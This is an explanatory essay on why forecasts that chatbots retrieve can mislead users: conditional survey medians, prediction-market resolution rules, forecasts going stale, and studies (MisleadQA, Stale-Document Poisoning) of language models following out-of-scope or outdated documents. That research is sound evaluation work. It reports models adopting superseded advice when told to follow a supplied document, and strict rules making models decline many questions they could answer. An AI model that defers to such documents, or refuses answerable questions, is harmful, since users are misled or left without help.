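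Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when they would expect this, assuming it happened before 2100. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Someone who reads "median 2050" will probably take it to mean a 50% chance by 2050. But that 50% applies only if the milestone comes this century, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that it does:

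P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100)

The median expert put the chance of reaching the milestone this century at 80%, so the experts' 50% by 2050 becomes 40% (0.8 × 0.5). If that chance were 90%, the result would be 45%. The same calculation works for the other years for which the institute published figures.

| Experts' chance of the milestone | As published, assuming it comes before 2100 | With a 90% chance that it does | With the experts' median of 80% |
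|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 22.5% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Using the 80% figure, the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached moves from 2050 to about 2057, assuming a straight line between the published points. The superforecasters also gave a median of 80% for this century, so their 50% by 2047 becomes 40% as well. These results are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, and the panelists who thought AGI likely this century may also have expected it soonest.

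The institute's heading leaves out the condition and gives only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A chatbot could repeat that heading accurately and still mislead its user. A footnote on the same page also sets a different threshold, describing the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. A user could get either definition, depending on which part of the page the model used.

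Readers can also easily miss who decides the outcome. Strictly, panelists forecast what most of the panel would come to agree on, and experts may recognise a milestone years after it happens, or argue about it indefinitely. The Forecasting Research Institute's early reports on the panel had made a related mistake, presenting forecasts of the share of panelists who would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as if they were the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the error. A 30% forecast of that share means that about three panelists in ten are expected to pick the scenario, which is compatible with almost any probability that it will happen.

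### Two wordings of full automation

An older survey shows that wording can change forecasts far more than the logical difference between the questions would suggest. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025, reports how soon the respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and, in another question, when they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. In both questions, it told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

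The combined forecast gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so neither date is a good guide to what researchers think now, but the 69-year gap still needs explaining. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. "All tasks by 2047" should therefore be no more likely than "all occupations by 2047", but the researchers' answers made it much more likely. Their forecast for occupations reached 10% only in 2037, and a straight line from there to 50% in 2116 gives roughly 15% by 2047, compared with 50% for tasks.

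The gap appears in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey, from 2016, reports that 352 researchers gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, much later than the forecast for all tasks. In 2022, the dates for a 50% chance were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That seems too weak an explanation, because respondents would have needed to think such a disruption at least 70% likely to bring 50% down to 15%. Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers,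 and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Picturing a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further off. In a 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggest that people may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

Even the form of the answer made a difference. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half for the years by which the milestone would reach certain probabilities. For all tasks, the first group's 50% point was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so the event itself can't explain the difference. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

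Limits based on narrower and wider questions are therefore less dependable for surveys than for markets. On a market, traders can profit when a narrower contract costs more than a wider one, and their trades tend to correct the prices. Nobody profits from correcting a survey, and the two questions may have gone to different people. A survey result that a chatbot finds for a narrower or wider question may therefore not be a valid lower or upper limit on the answer to the user's question.

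AI Impacts' later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merges the answers to the two wordings. It suggests reporting a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This summarizes the researchers' beliefs more fairly than 2047 or 2116 alone, but it doesn't tell a user which of the two dates to expect. A chatbot that finds only the survey's abstract will also retrieve both original dates with no explanation of why they differ.

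### A raid that was not an invasion

Early on 3 January 2026, US special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. According to Quartz, the raid killed 75 people. By then, traders had staked more than $10.5 million on Polymarket contracts titled "Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by…?", most of it on the contract with a 31 January deadline.

Many people would call such a raid an invasion, but the rules on Polymarket's page for the contracts required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The company announced that a "snatch-and-extract mission" did not qualify, even though President Trump had said the US would "run" the country. The price fell below 5 cents, and the January contract later resolved as No.

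Polymarket also had contracts titled "US forces in Venezuela by…?". These required only that US military personnel enter the country on land, and special forces counted, according to a copy of the rules in Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by…?*. The raid clearly met that standard. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that "Maduro out", another contract with a 31 January deadline, resolved as Yes. So the same raid led to a Yes on one Polymarket contract and a No on another with the same deadline. A chatbot asked for "the odds of US military action in Venezuela" could have found a price near 100% or below 5%, depending on which contract it opened.

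Comparing sets of outcomes is of little use here. An invasion would almost certainly involve US troops entering Venezuela, so the probability for "US forces" is roughly a maximum for the probability for "invade". Once the troops had landed, that maximum was 100%.

Inside knowledge of the raid would not have been enough to predict how each market's rules would apply to it. Prosecutors have charged a US soldier, Van Dyke, with using classified information about the operation to place about 13 bets totaling around $33,034. All were on Yes, in markets that included "US forces in Venezuela", "Maduro out" and "invade". The trade publication InGame reports that most of these markets paid out, but the invasion market did not.

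The invasion contracts also show why a question's start date is worth checking as well as its deadline. A contract with an earlier deadline is normally narrower. But the contract for 31 December 2025 covered events from 6 September, while the one for 31 January 2026 covered them only from 3 November. An invasion in October would have resolved the December contract as Yes and the January contract as No. There was no invasion in October, so the December contract was still narrower in practice.

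A second dispute shows that a market's rules can also make an ordinary-looking price a conditional forecast. Kalshi ran a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office before 1 March 2026. Khamenei was killed on 28 February, and many traders expected the market to resolve Yes. Kalshi instead applied a "death carveout" in its rules and settled the contracts at the last price before his death. Traders responded with a $54 million class action, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. On 2 March, Kalshi filed an amendment to add this kind of settlement explicitly to its exchange rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

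With such a rule, the price no longer measures the chance that the leader will be out of office. Let *a* be the chance that the leader leaves alive before the deadline, and *d* the chance that the leader dies in office first. A Yes share pays a dollar in the first case and roughly its own price, *p*, in the second, if the price stays steady until the death. A fair price then satisfies *p* = *a* + *dp*, which gives

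*p* = *a* / (1 − *d*)

The fair price is the probability that the leader leaves office, given that the leader does not die in office. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leader leaves alive by the deadline and a 20% chance that the leader dies in office by then. The leader has a 30% chance of being out by the deadline, but the fair price is 12.5 cents. A chatbot that reported this price as the chance of the leader being out of office would give less than half the real probability, even if the price were current.

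## How quickly does a forecast go out of date?

A forecast that exactly matches a user's question can still be too old to relay. Forecasters revise a probability when they learn something new, such as a poll result or a minister's resignation. They also revise it when nothing happens, because each quiet week leaves less time before the deadline. Quiet weeks move the probability in a predictable direction, unlike news, so the two effects need to be calculated separately.

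### What news does to an old forecast

Suppose a forecaster says 30% today but expects to say 40% next week. That expectation must rest on information the forecaster already has, so they should say 40% now. A coherent forecaster's number today therefore equals the number they expect, on average, to give next week. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this property to test language model agents. If an agent's current belief predicts the direction of its next revision, the agent has failed to use information it already had.

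So nobody can correct an old forecast for unknown news by nudging it up or down. It is still possible to work out how much accuracy the old number is likely to cost, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. Let *p* be the old forecast, *q* the forecast a well-informed person would give now, and *X* the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

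(*p* − *X*)² = (*p* − *q*)² + 2(*p* − *q*)(*q* − *X*) + (*q* − *X*)²

The left side is the old forecast's Brier score, and the last term is the current forecast's. The middle term averages zero because *X* equals 1 with probability *q*. Using the old forecast therefore adds (*p* − *q*)² to the score on average, which is the square of the forecast's change since its as-of date. A change from 30% to 40% worsens the average score by 0.01, and a change from 30% to 70% worsens it by 0.16.

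Someone who doesn't know *q* has to average this cost over everything *q* might be. By the time the question resolves, *q* has gone to 1 with probability *p* or to 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected total is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

For a 30% forecast this is 0.21. It is highest for a 50% forecast, at 0.25, and below 0.05 for a 5% forecast.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turned this into a test of forecasters. It compares movement, the sum of the squares of a forecaster's revisions, with the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. For a coherent forecaster the two are equal on average, over any period and however the news arrives. One of the paper's examples is the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is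 tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, all of which is gone after the second toss.

The formula gives the total expected loss of accuracy but not when it occurs. A 30% forecast about a court ruling due on 1 June may hardly change until that morning and then lose the whole 0.21 at once. Other forecasts lose a little accuracy every week. Once a tenth of the uncertainty has been resolved, the expected loss for a 30% forecast is 0.021, which corresponds to a typical change in the probability of about 14 percentage points. A forecast's age in days is a poor guide to its accuracy unless you also know what was due to happen on those days.

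Real forecasters come fairly close to this ideal. Augenblick and Rabin found that the prices of sports contracts on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount once they had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. They also found that the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Some of an individual's later revisions are therefore likely to be overreactions, and the original forecast may be less outdated than they suggest. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a more specific pattern, in which people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If forecasters do this, even their newest numbers may not have moved far enough after major news.

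Random error in price readings also looks like movement. If each reading is randomly off by about 2 cents, each step between readings adds 0.0008 to the measured movement on average. Over a hundred daily steps that comes to 0.08, more than a third of the 0.21 expected from a 30% forecast. Comparing one old price with one new price adds only 0.0008, so it is the better way to check whether a forecast is stale.

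### When nothing happens before the deadline

In the early-election example, a page dated 1 January gave a 40% chance that someone would call an early election by 31 December. Assume that the chance of a call is the same in every month, as long as nobody has called one yet. The chance of getting through the whole year without a call is 60%, so the chance of getting through one month is 0.6^(1/12), or 95.8%. The monthly chance of a call is the remaining 4.2%. With *m* months left and no call so far, the forecast should be

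1 − 0.6^(*m*/12)

This gives about 22.5% with six months left and 4.2% with one month left. The chatbot's answer of "40%" on 1 December was therefore almost ten times too high, even for the question that the page's forecast addressed.

The user had asked whether Country X would hold the election this year, which also requires time for a campaign. Suppose again that the country always votes 45 days after an election is called. The election must then be called by 16 November for the vote to take place by 31 December.

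| Date, if nobody has called an election yet | Chance of a call by 31 December | Chance of a vote by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 40% | 36% |
| 1 July | 22.5% | 18% |
| 1 October | 12% | 6% |
| 1 November | 8% | 2% |
| 1 December | 4.2% | 0% |

The 36% is slightly above the earlier 35% because a constant monthly chance puts a few more of the calls early in the year. By 1 December, a vote this year is impossible unless the country changes its rules. A strict minimum campaign length of 31 days or more would also rule it out, even if campaigns usually last longer than the minimum.

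This steady fall is consistent with the rule that a coherent forecaster can't predict the next revision, because on 1 January the forecaster doesn't know whether anyone will call an election before July. There is a 22.5% chance that someone will, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 77.5% chance that no one will, which would lower it to 22.5%. The weighted average is still 40%. The fall is predictable only for someone who knows that nobody has called an election. A user who asks in December whether one will happen probably knows that, and a model can usually find out with one search.

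If the event hasn't happened yet, a low forecast shrinks roughly in proportion to the time left, so 10% for the year becomes about 5% at the halfway point. A high forecast shrinks proportionally less at first. A 90% forecast for the year falls to 68% after six months and to 17% with one month left.

When a question asks whether something will last, the probability rises as time passes without incident. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins if no gaffe occurs before election day. If the chance of a gaffe is one half each week, the politician's chance of winning is 12.5% with three weeks left, rising to 25% after one week without a gaffe and 50% after two. Similarly, an old forecast that a ceasefire will hold until December is probably too low if the ceasefire is still holding in November. A quiet week doesn't have this effect on a forecast of who will win a scheduled election,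 because it favours neither candidate.

### When the monthly chance is not constant

Polymarket's contracts on a US strike on Iran show how badly the assumption of a constant daily chance can fail. On 21 February, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 0.20. With a constant daily chance, the probability of a strike would have been 70% by 31 March and over 99.9% by 31 December. The contracts for those dates traded at 0.63 and 0.75, so traders thought a strike would probably come soon or not at all.

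Prices for several deadlines make it possible to drop the assumption altogether. If March had ended without a strike, the February prices would have implied a chance for the rest of the year of

(0.75 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 32%

The strike came on 28 February, but if it had not happened by April, anyone still repeating the 75% would have given a probability more than double the updated figure. The updated figure reflects only the weeks that passed without a strike, and any news since 21 February could change it.

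A scheduled event can also keep an old forecast accurate. If the entire 40% chance of an early call came from a budget vote on 15 December, the forecast would still be 40% on 1 December. The chatbot would be right about a call, though still wrong about a vote. Applying the constant-chance formula would make the accurate forecast wrong, so a model should check for scheduled events before using the formula.

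When forecasters are unsure how large the monthly chance is, a forecast can fall faster than the formula gives. Suppose a government is equally likely to be stable, with no chance of calling an early election, or shaky, with an 80% chance of calling one within the year. The forecast on 1 January is again 40%. Each month without a call makes it more likely that the government is stable, so the forecast falls to 17% by July and 2.3% by December, compared with 22.5% and 4.2% under a constant chance. For projects that need preparation, such as a rocket launch, the forecast tends to stay above the formula's figure, because the monthly chance rises as the work nears completion.

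### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new forecasts four times between 31 December 2025 and 10 November 2026. It became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI progress speeds up sharply. Its forecasts refer to several milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
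- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is one that would lead a company to rely on AI researchers alone rather than employ the best human researchers without any AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The group also uses this definition for AGI.

The dates in the table are medians, except in the last row. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are two of the group's forecasters.

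| As of | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| 31 December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| 27 January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

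Suppose a user asks in December 2026 when AI will replace human AI researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the November forecast, predicts that this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. A chatbot that found *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) might answer "mid-2028" or "mid-2030". Those dates are outdated, and they are for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone.

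The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lasted 86 days. They changed mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was less than 4%.

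An AI that can replace a company's researchers should also be able to replace its programmers. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder must therefore have moved from January 2030 to the end of 2027 or earlier, a change of at least two years in under three months.

The same news may affect some forecasts more than others. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about how quickly an AI that can do this would surpass experts in other fields. Someone who expected progress to stall between those two milestones would have no reason to change their forecast for the second. If Tadepalli is right, the report made old forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher out of date but gave little reason to revise old forecasts of TED-AI.

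Before 2026, the dates had been moving later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The next update moved the date about a year and a half earlier, so extending the trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The passing of time explains only part of the earlier delay. If the monthly chance of AGI is constant, the median date moves one year later for every year that passes without AGI, but Kokotajlo's moved by more than three.

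At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for full coding automation back by roughly three to five years. The group reported that this was mainly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less because of new evidence. A chatbot that searched for events since the previous forecast would have found little to suggest that the forecast was out of date.

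The number of years a forecast date moves is also a poor guide to how surprising the news was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a forecaster's expected value for a quantity can swing back and forth by any amount without showing that the forecaster is incoherent, because the swings may be small compared with the range of possible values. Lifland's range in August was very wide, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance only by October 2070.

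Newspaper reports made the changes harder to follow. The group objected that the Guardian and other newspapers had compared its old *most likely* year with a later result that was closer to a median. Some had also presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. A chatbot that summarised those articles accurately would have reported a change of mind based on two different statistics from two different people.

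The group has also changed the condition attached to its forecasts, clarifying in August that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. For a user who wants to know what will actually happen, the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date should be somewhat lower, because regulation or a voluntary pause could slow development.

Even links to newer forecasts can go out of date. A November 2025 note on the *AI 2027* page links to "our latest forecasts". The link leads to forecasts dated 26 January 2026, although the same page also links to *AI 2040*, which the group released in July. The January article instead refers readers to the group's "views as of April 2026", a dated description that stays accurate after later updates.

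### How forecasting sites and markets deal with age

The recency weighting that Metaculus applies to its median can make a large difference. Suppose four people forecast 40% in January and three others forecast 5% in November. The ordinary median is 40%. If each November forecast counts twice, the newer group has six votes to the older group's four, and the median becomes 5%. (Metaculus uses its own weights, so this shows only the principle.)

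Giving recent forecasts more weight helps only when some people have forecast recently, because weights change the influence of forecasts relative to each other. If all seven people had forecast 40% in January and never updated their forecasts, the weighted median in December would still be 40%. Forecasts on questions with a deadline are especially likely to go out of date, because forecasters need to lower them regularly as the deadline approaches, even when there is no news to prompt a change. A reader could better judge how current the median is from the date of the latest individual forecast than from the date a chatbot opened the page.

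Researchers could use market data to measure directly how much accuracy old prices lose. For the same set of markets, they could compute the average Brier score of prices 90 days and 30 days before resolution, then subtract the later score from the earlier one. If the later prices are sound probabilities, the difference is the average increase in Brier score from using a price that is 60 days old.

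The comparison has to use the same markets at both dates, so the figures in Le's study can't be used. Le sorted 58.7 million Kalshi trades and 135.6 million Polymarket trades into nine groups by how much time the market had left, from under an hour to more than a month. Many markets last only a day or so and are never in the longest group, so the groups differ in subject as well as in time left.

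Le also measured calibration, which is whether events priced at 75 cents happen 75% of the time. But even a perfectly calibrated forecast can go out of date. If it rains on 30% of December days in some city, 30% is a well-calibrated forecast in June for rain on 1 December, but a poor one on the evening of 30 November when a storm is approaching.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) uses one price per market per day to test whether prices are less reliable when a market is further from its end. According to the paper, quotes in thinly traded long-term markets may themselves be stale.

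It also corrects for the cost of locking up money until a market settles. If traders pay only 95 cents for a guaranteed dollar a year from now, a contract priced at 57 cents corresponds to a probability of 60%, because 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60. That contract would drift up to 60 cents as settlement approached, even if the probability never changed. This 3-cent rise over a year is far smaller than the early-election forecast's fall from 40% to 4.2%.

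## Why do models use retrieved evidence that does not apply?

A page with an old or mismatched forecast often includes details that reveal the problem, such as the forecast's date or the deadline in its question. A model that repeats the forecast may have failed to detect the problem, or detected it and given the number anyway. It may also defer to whatever text a search returns, even when it has better information. Most experiments that help separate these explanations use factual questions, such as what a state's minimum wage was in a given year. The closest evidence on forecasts comes from ForecastBench, a test in which some models receive a market price that is ten days old.

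### A true sentence about the wrong year

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 959 multiple-choice questions, with or without a sentence of evidence. They wrote three such sentences for each question. One question asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25, and its three sentences gave the following facts.

| Sentence | Date | Wage | True? | Applies to the question? |
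|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 January 1997 | $4.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Out-of-scope | 1 January 1998 | $5.15 | Yes | No |
| False | 1 January 1997 | $5.15 | No | Yes |

The out-of-scope sentence and the false one support the same wrong answer, so Wang and colleagues could compare their effects on the same question. The models could also choose one of two other wages or "Insufficient information".

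These results cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without evidence, which separates the effect of the evidence from ignorance. Models switched to the wrong answer on 29.3% of these questions after reading the out-of-scope sentence and on 75.4% after reading the false sentence. After the out-of-scope sentence, they kept the right answer on 56.8% and chose "Insufficient information" on 12.2%. One model, OLMo-2-13B, raised the out-of-scope average considerably by switching to the wrong answer on 72.8% of its questions, while the other five averaged 20.6%.

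In most questions, the out-of-scope sentence was about another date, place or entity. In a separate set of 25 questions, it was about a different condition, such as a film's Blu-ray release date when the question was about the digital download. The out-of-scope sentence misled models on 21.0% of these, but this figure is rough because each model had only 10 to 15 usable questions.

When models also received the right sentence, the out-of-scope sentence misled them only 0.9% of the time. Those two sentences don't conflict, since a wage can be $4.25 in one year and $5.15 in the next. Models followed the false sentence 21.0% of the time, even though it contradicts the right one. They followed it 38.1% of the time when it came before the right sentence and 3.9% when it came after.

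The first of these results is less reassuring for forecasts than for facts. A better search can find Nebraska's minimum wage for 1997 because someone has recorded it. But there may be no current forecast for the exact question a user asks, and then the out-of-scope page is the best result a search can return.

### Right answers that were guesses

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may have guessed. Wang and colleagues drew their questions from three sources, and the effect of the out-of-scope sentence varied widely by source. The third column below shows their published counts divided by the number of questions.

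| Questions | What differs in the out-of-scope sentence | Correct with no evidence | Misled by the out-of-scope sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and places that share a name | Entity | 30% | 74% |
| State minimum wages | State | 39% | 31% |
| State minimum wages | Date | 44% | 36% |
| General knowledge | Date | 49% | 28% |
| General knowledge | Place | 80% | 8% |

The first row includes questions such as the population of one of two Ohio townships called Adams. A model that picked at random among the four substantive answers would get 25% right, so 30% suggests that many of the correct answers were lucky guesses. It is not very surprising that a model with no idea of a township's population picks the figure it is given. But the groups also differ in wording and subject, so guessing may not explain the whole pattern.

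To check for lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues rearranged the options on 200 questions. Among questions that a model got right in all three arrangements, the out-of-scope sentence misled models on 17.6%, down from 27.7%. Without OLMo-2-13B, the figure was 9.5%, so a true sentence about something else sometimes changes the other models' answers even when those answers aren't lucky guesses. The false sentence still misled models on more than half of these questions.

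A model can't have memorized the probability of an early election in the way it might have memorized who was prime minister of India in 2012. Forecast questions may therefore resemble the township questions more than general-knowledge questions, and models may follow out-of-scope forecasts more often than the 29.3% average suggests, though nobody has tested this. It is often right to use such a forecast as evidence, for instance as an upper limit, but it is a mistake to repeat the number unchanged.

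### Noticing a mismatch, then answering anyway

In a separate test on the same 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each sentence applied to the question. The models correctly rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope sentences, even though each stated its own date, place or entity. Gemma-3-12B rejected 194 of the 200, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected only 65.

Models did much better on mismatches they had recognised. The out-of-scope sentence misled them on 66.1% of the questions where they had judged it applicable, and on 20.3% of those where they had correctly rejected it (about 12% excluding OLMo-2-13B). Part of this difference could arise because, on some questions, it is easier both to recognise the mismatch and to answer correctly.

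In the published counts for this sample, the six models together gave the wrong answer supported by the out-of-scope sentence 154 times. In 76 of those cases, the same model had recognised the mismatch when asked about it. Failure to recognise the mismatch therefore explains only about half of the mistakes, unless the models didn't check for it while answering. That is possible, because Wang and colleagues asked for the judgment and the answer in separate requests.

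The models also seem to fail for different reasons. In 13 of its 14 mistakes, Gemma-3-12B had identified the mismatch but still used the sentence. Qwen3-32B mostly failed to detect the mismatch, judging the sentence applicable in 16 of its 21 mistakes.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only evidence about the exact entity, time and conditions in the question. They also told them not to correct the evidence using outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if no suitable evidence remained. When the out-of-scope sentence was the only evidence, these instructions cut wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1%. But "Insufficient information" answers rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

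The models were following the instruction, but they had previously answered all of these questions correctly with no help. The instruction lowered correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3% even when the only sentence supplied was the right one. A chatbot that strictly followed such a rule would give fewer misleading forecasts, but it would also decline many questions about the future that it could have usefully answered with a range or a rough estimate.

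The multiple-choice format limits how far these results apply to chatbots. A model that can only return a letter can't add "but that was the 1998 figure", as a chatbot could. But real web pages are longer and often leave the date or place implicit, which makes mismatches harder to spot. The six models were also fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning step by step first. Larger models that reason before they answer may do better, but MisleadQA didn't include any.

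### When official guidance has changed

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied evidence that used to be correct. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades. The models answered in two or three sentences of their own, which avoids the limits of multiple choice.

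Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without help and added a short document with the old recommendation and its year. They called an answer "poisoned" if it was no longer correct. With a neutral heading and no instruction, the document poisoned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

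With this kind of instruction, the rates for four models in four subjects ranged from 17% to 91%. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest rate, in software, and the highest, in medicine, so a model's size is a poor predictor of how easily an outdated document will mislead it.

The higher rates partly measure instruction-following, because the models were told to follow the document. The rates without an instruction are probably closer to what happens in an ordinary search, though the document's heading can also affect them. When Ahmed and colleagues labelled the old document "most current", still without an instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 37% to 61%, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. Web pages often carry similar labels, such as the expired market page that still gave a "current" probability of 100%.

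A more capable model, GPT-5.5, answered 92–100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the subject. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The samples outside medicine are small, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the medical result, since GPT-5.5 had answered those questions correctly without the document.

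The results fit better with the explanation that models habitually rely on supplied text. This habit also makes retrieval useful. When given an up-to-date document, the open-weight models correctly answered 97–100% of the medical questions they had previously got wrong. Models need such help with recent changes. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question about long-settled medical reversals, but only 87% of those about recent ones. However, models place much of the same reliance on documents that no longer apply.

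Models often still follow a document after labelling it outdated or uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues asked two models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but it also gave this label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so its labels partly reflected a general tendency to choose "superseded". In the answering test, it still answered incorrectly on 35 of the 53 questions whose documents it had labelled superseded. Qwen2.5-7B answered incorrectly on 36 of the 49 whose documents it had labelled uncertain. Both models had been told to follow the document, so the results show that an instruction can override a model's assessment of a document, not that models always ignore their assessments.

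### Publication dates and expiry dates

A model could in principle work out from the date that a document has expired. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. They kept the document, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the stated date of the question from one when the old recommendation was still valid to one when it had expired.

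The table shows how far the share of old answers fell, in percentage points, between the two dates. A model that always switched at the right time would score 100, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry date in a sentence | Expiry date in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
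| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use information about when evidence applies, but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. A document's date doesn't show whether its advice was later withdrawn, so a model given only dates had to recall the withdrawal from training, and may sometimes have been unable to. When the expiry date was stated, the model only had to compare two dates.

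The only stated end to a forecast's validity is its deadline. After that, nobody should use it as a live probability, and these results suggest that a large model could apply that rule if the page made it explicit. But a forecast also gradually loses accuracy before its deadline, and no page states when its 40% stopped being a good estimate. The experiment is therefore more relevant to expired markets than to the early-election page, whose deadline was still a month away.

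Ahmed and colleagues also examined the internal representations of the two largest models. A language model represents each piece of its prompt as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. They copied the numbers at the question's date from a prompt in which the recommendation was still valid into an otherwise identical prompt in which it had expired. This shifted the models back toward the old answer almost exactly as much as typing the earlier date would have. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect.

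That match is not very surprising, because the swap took place at the first layer, where the numbers represent little more than the date itself. It was close to retyping the date. The layers where the date starts to affect the answer are more informative. They were around the middle of Llama-3.1-70B and in the last third of Qwen2.5-72B. At first the effect came mainly through attention, the part of a model that carries information from one position to another.

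Many of the same attention components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check numbers against a threshold. The models therefore seem to judge expiry with a general ability to make comparisons rather than a mechanism specific to expiry. This analysis used 20 questions per model, all of which the model answered correctly on both dates, so it does not show why models fail.

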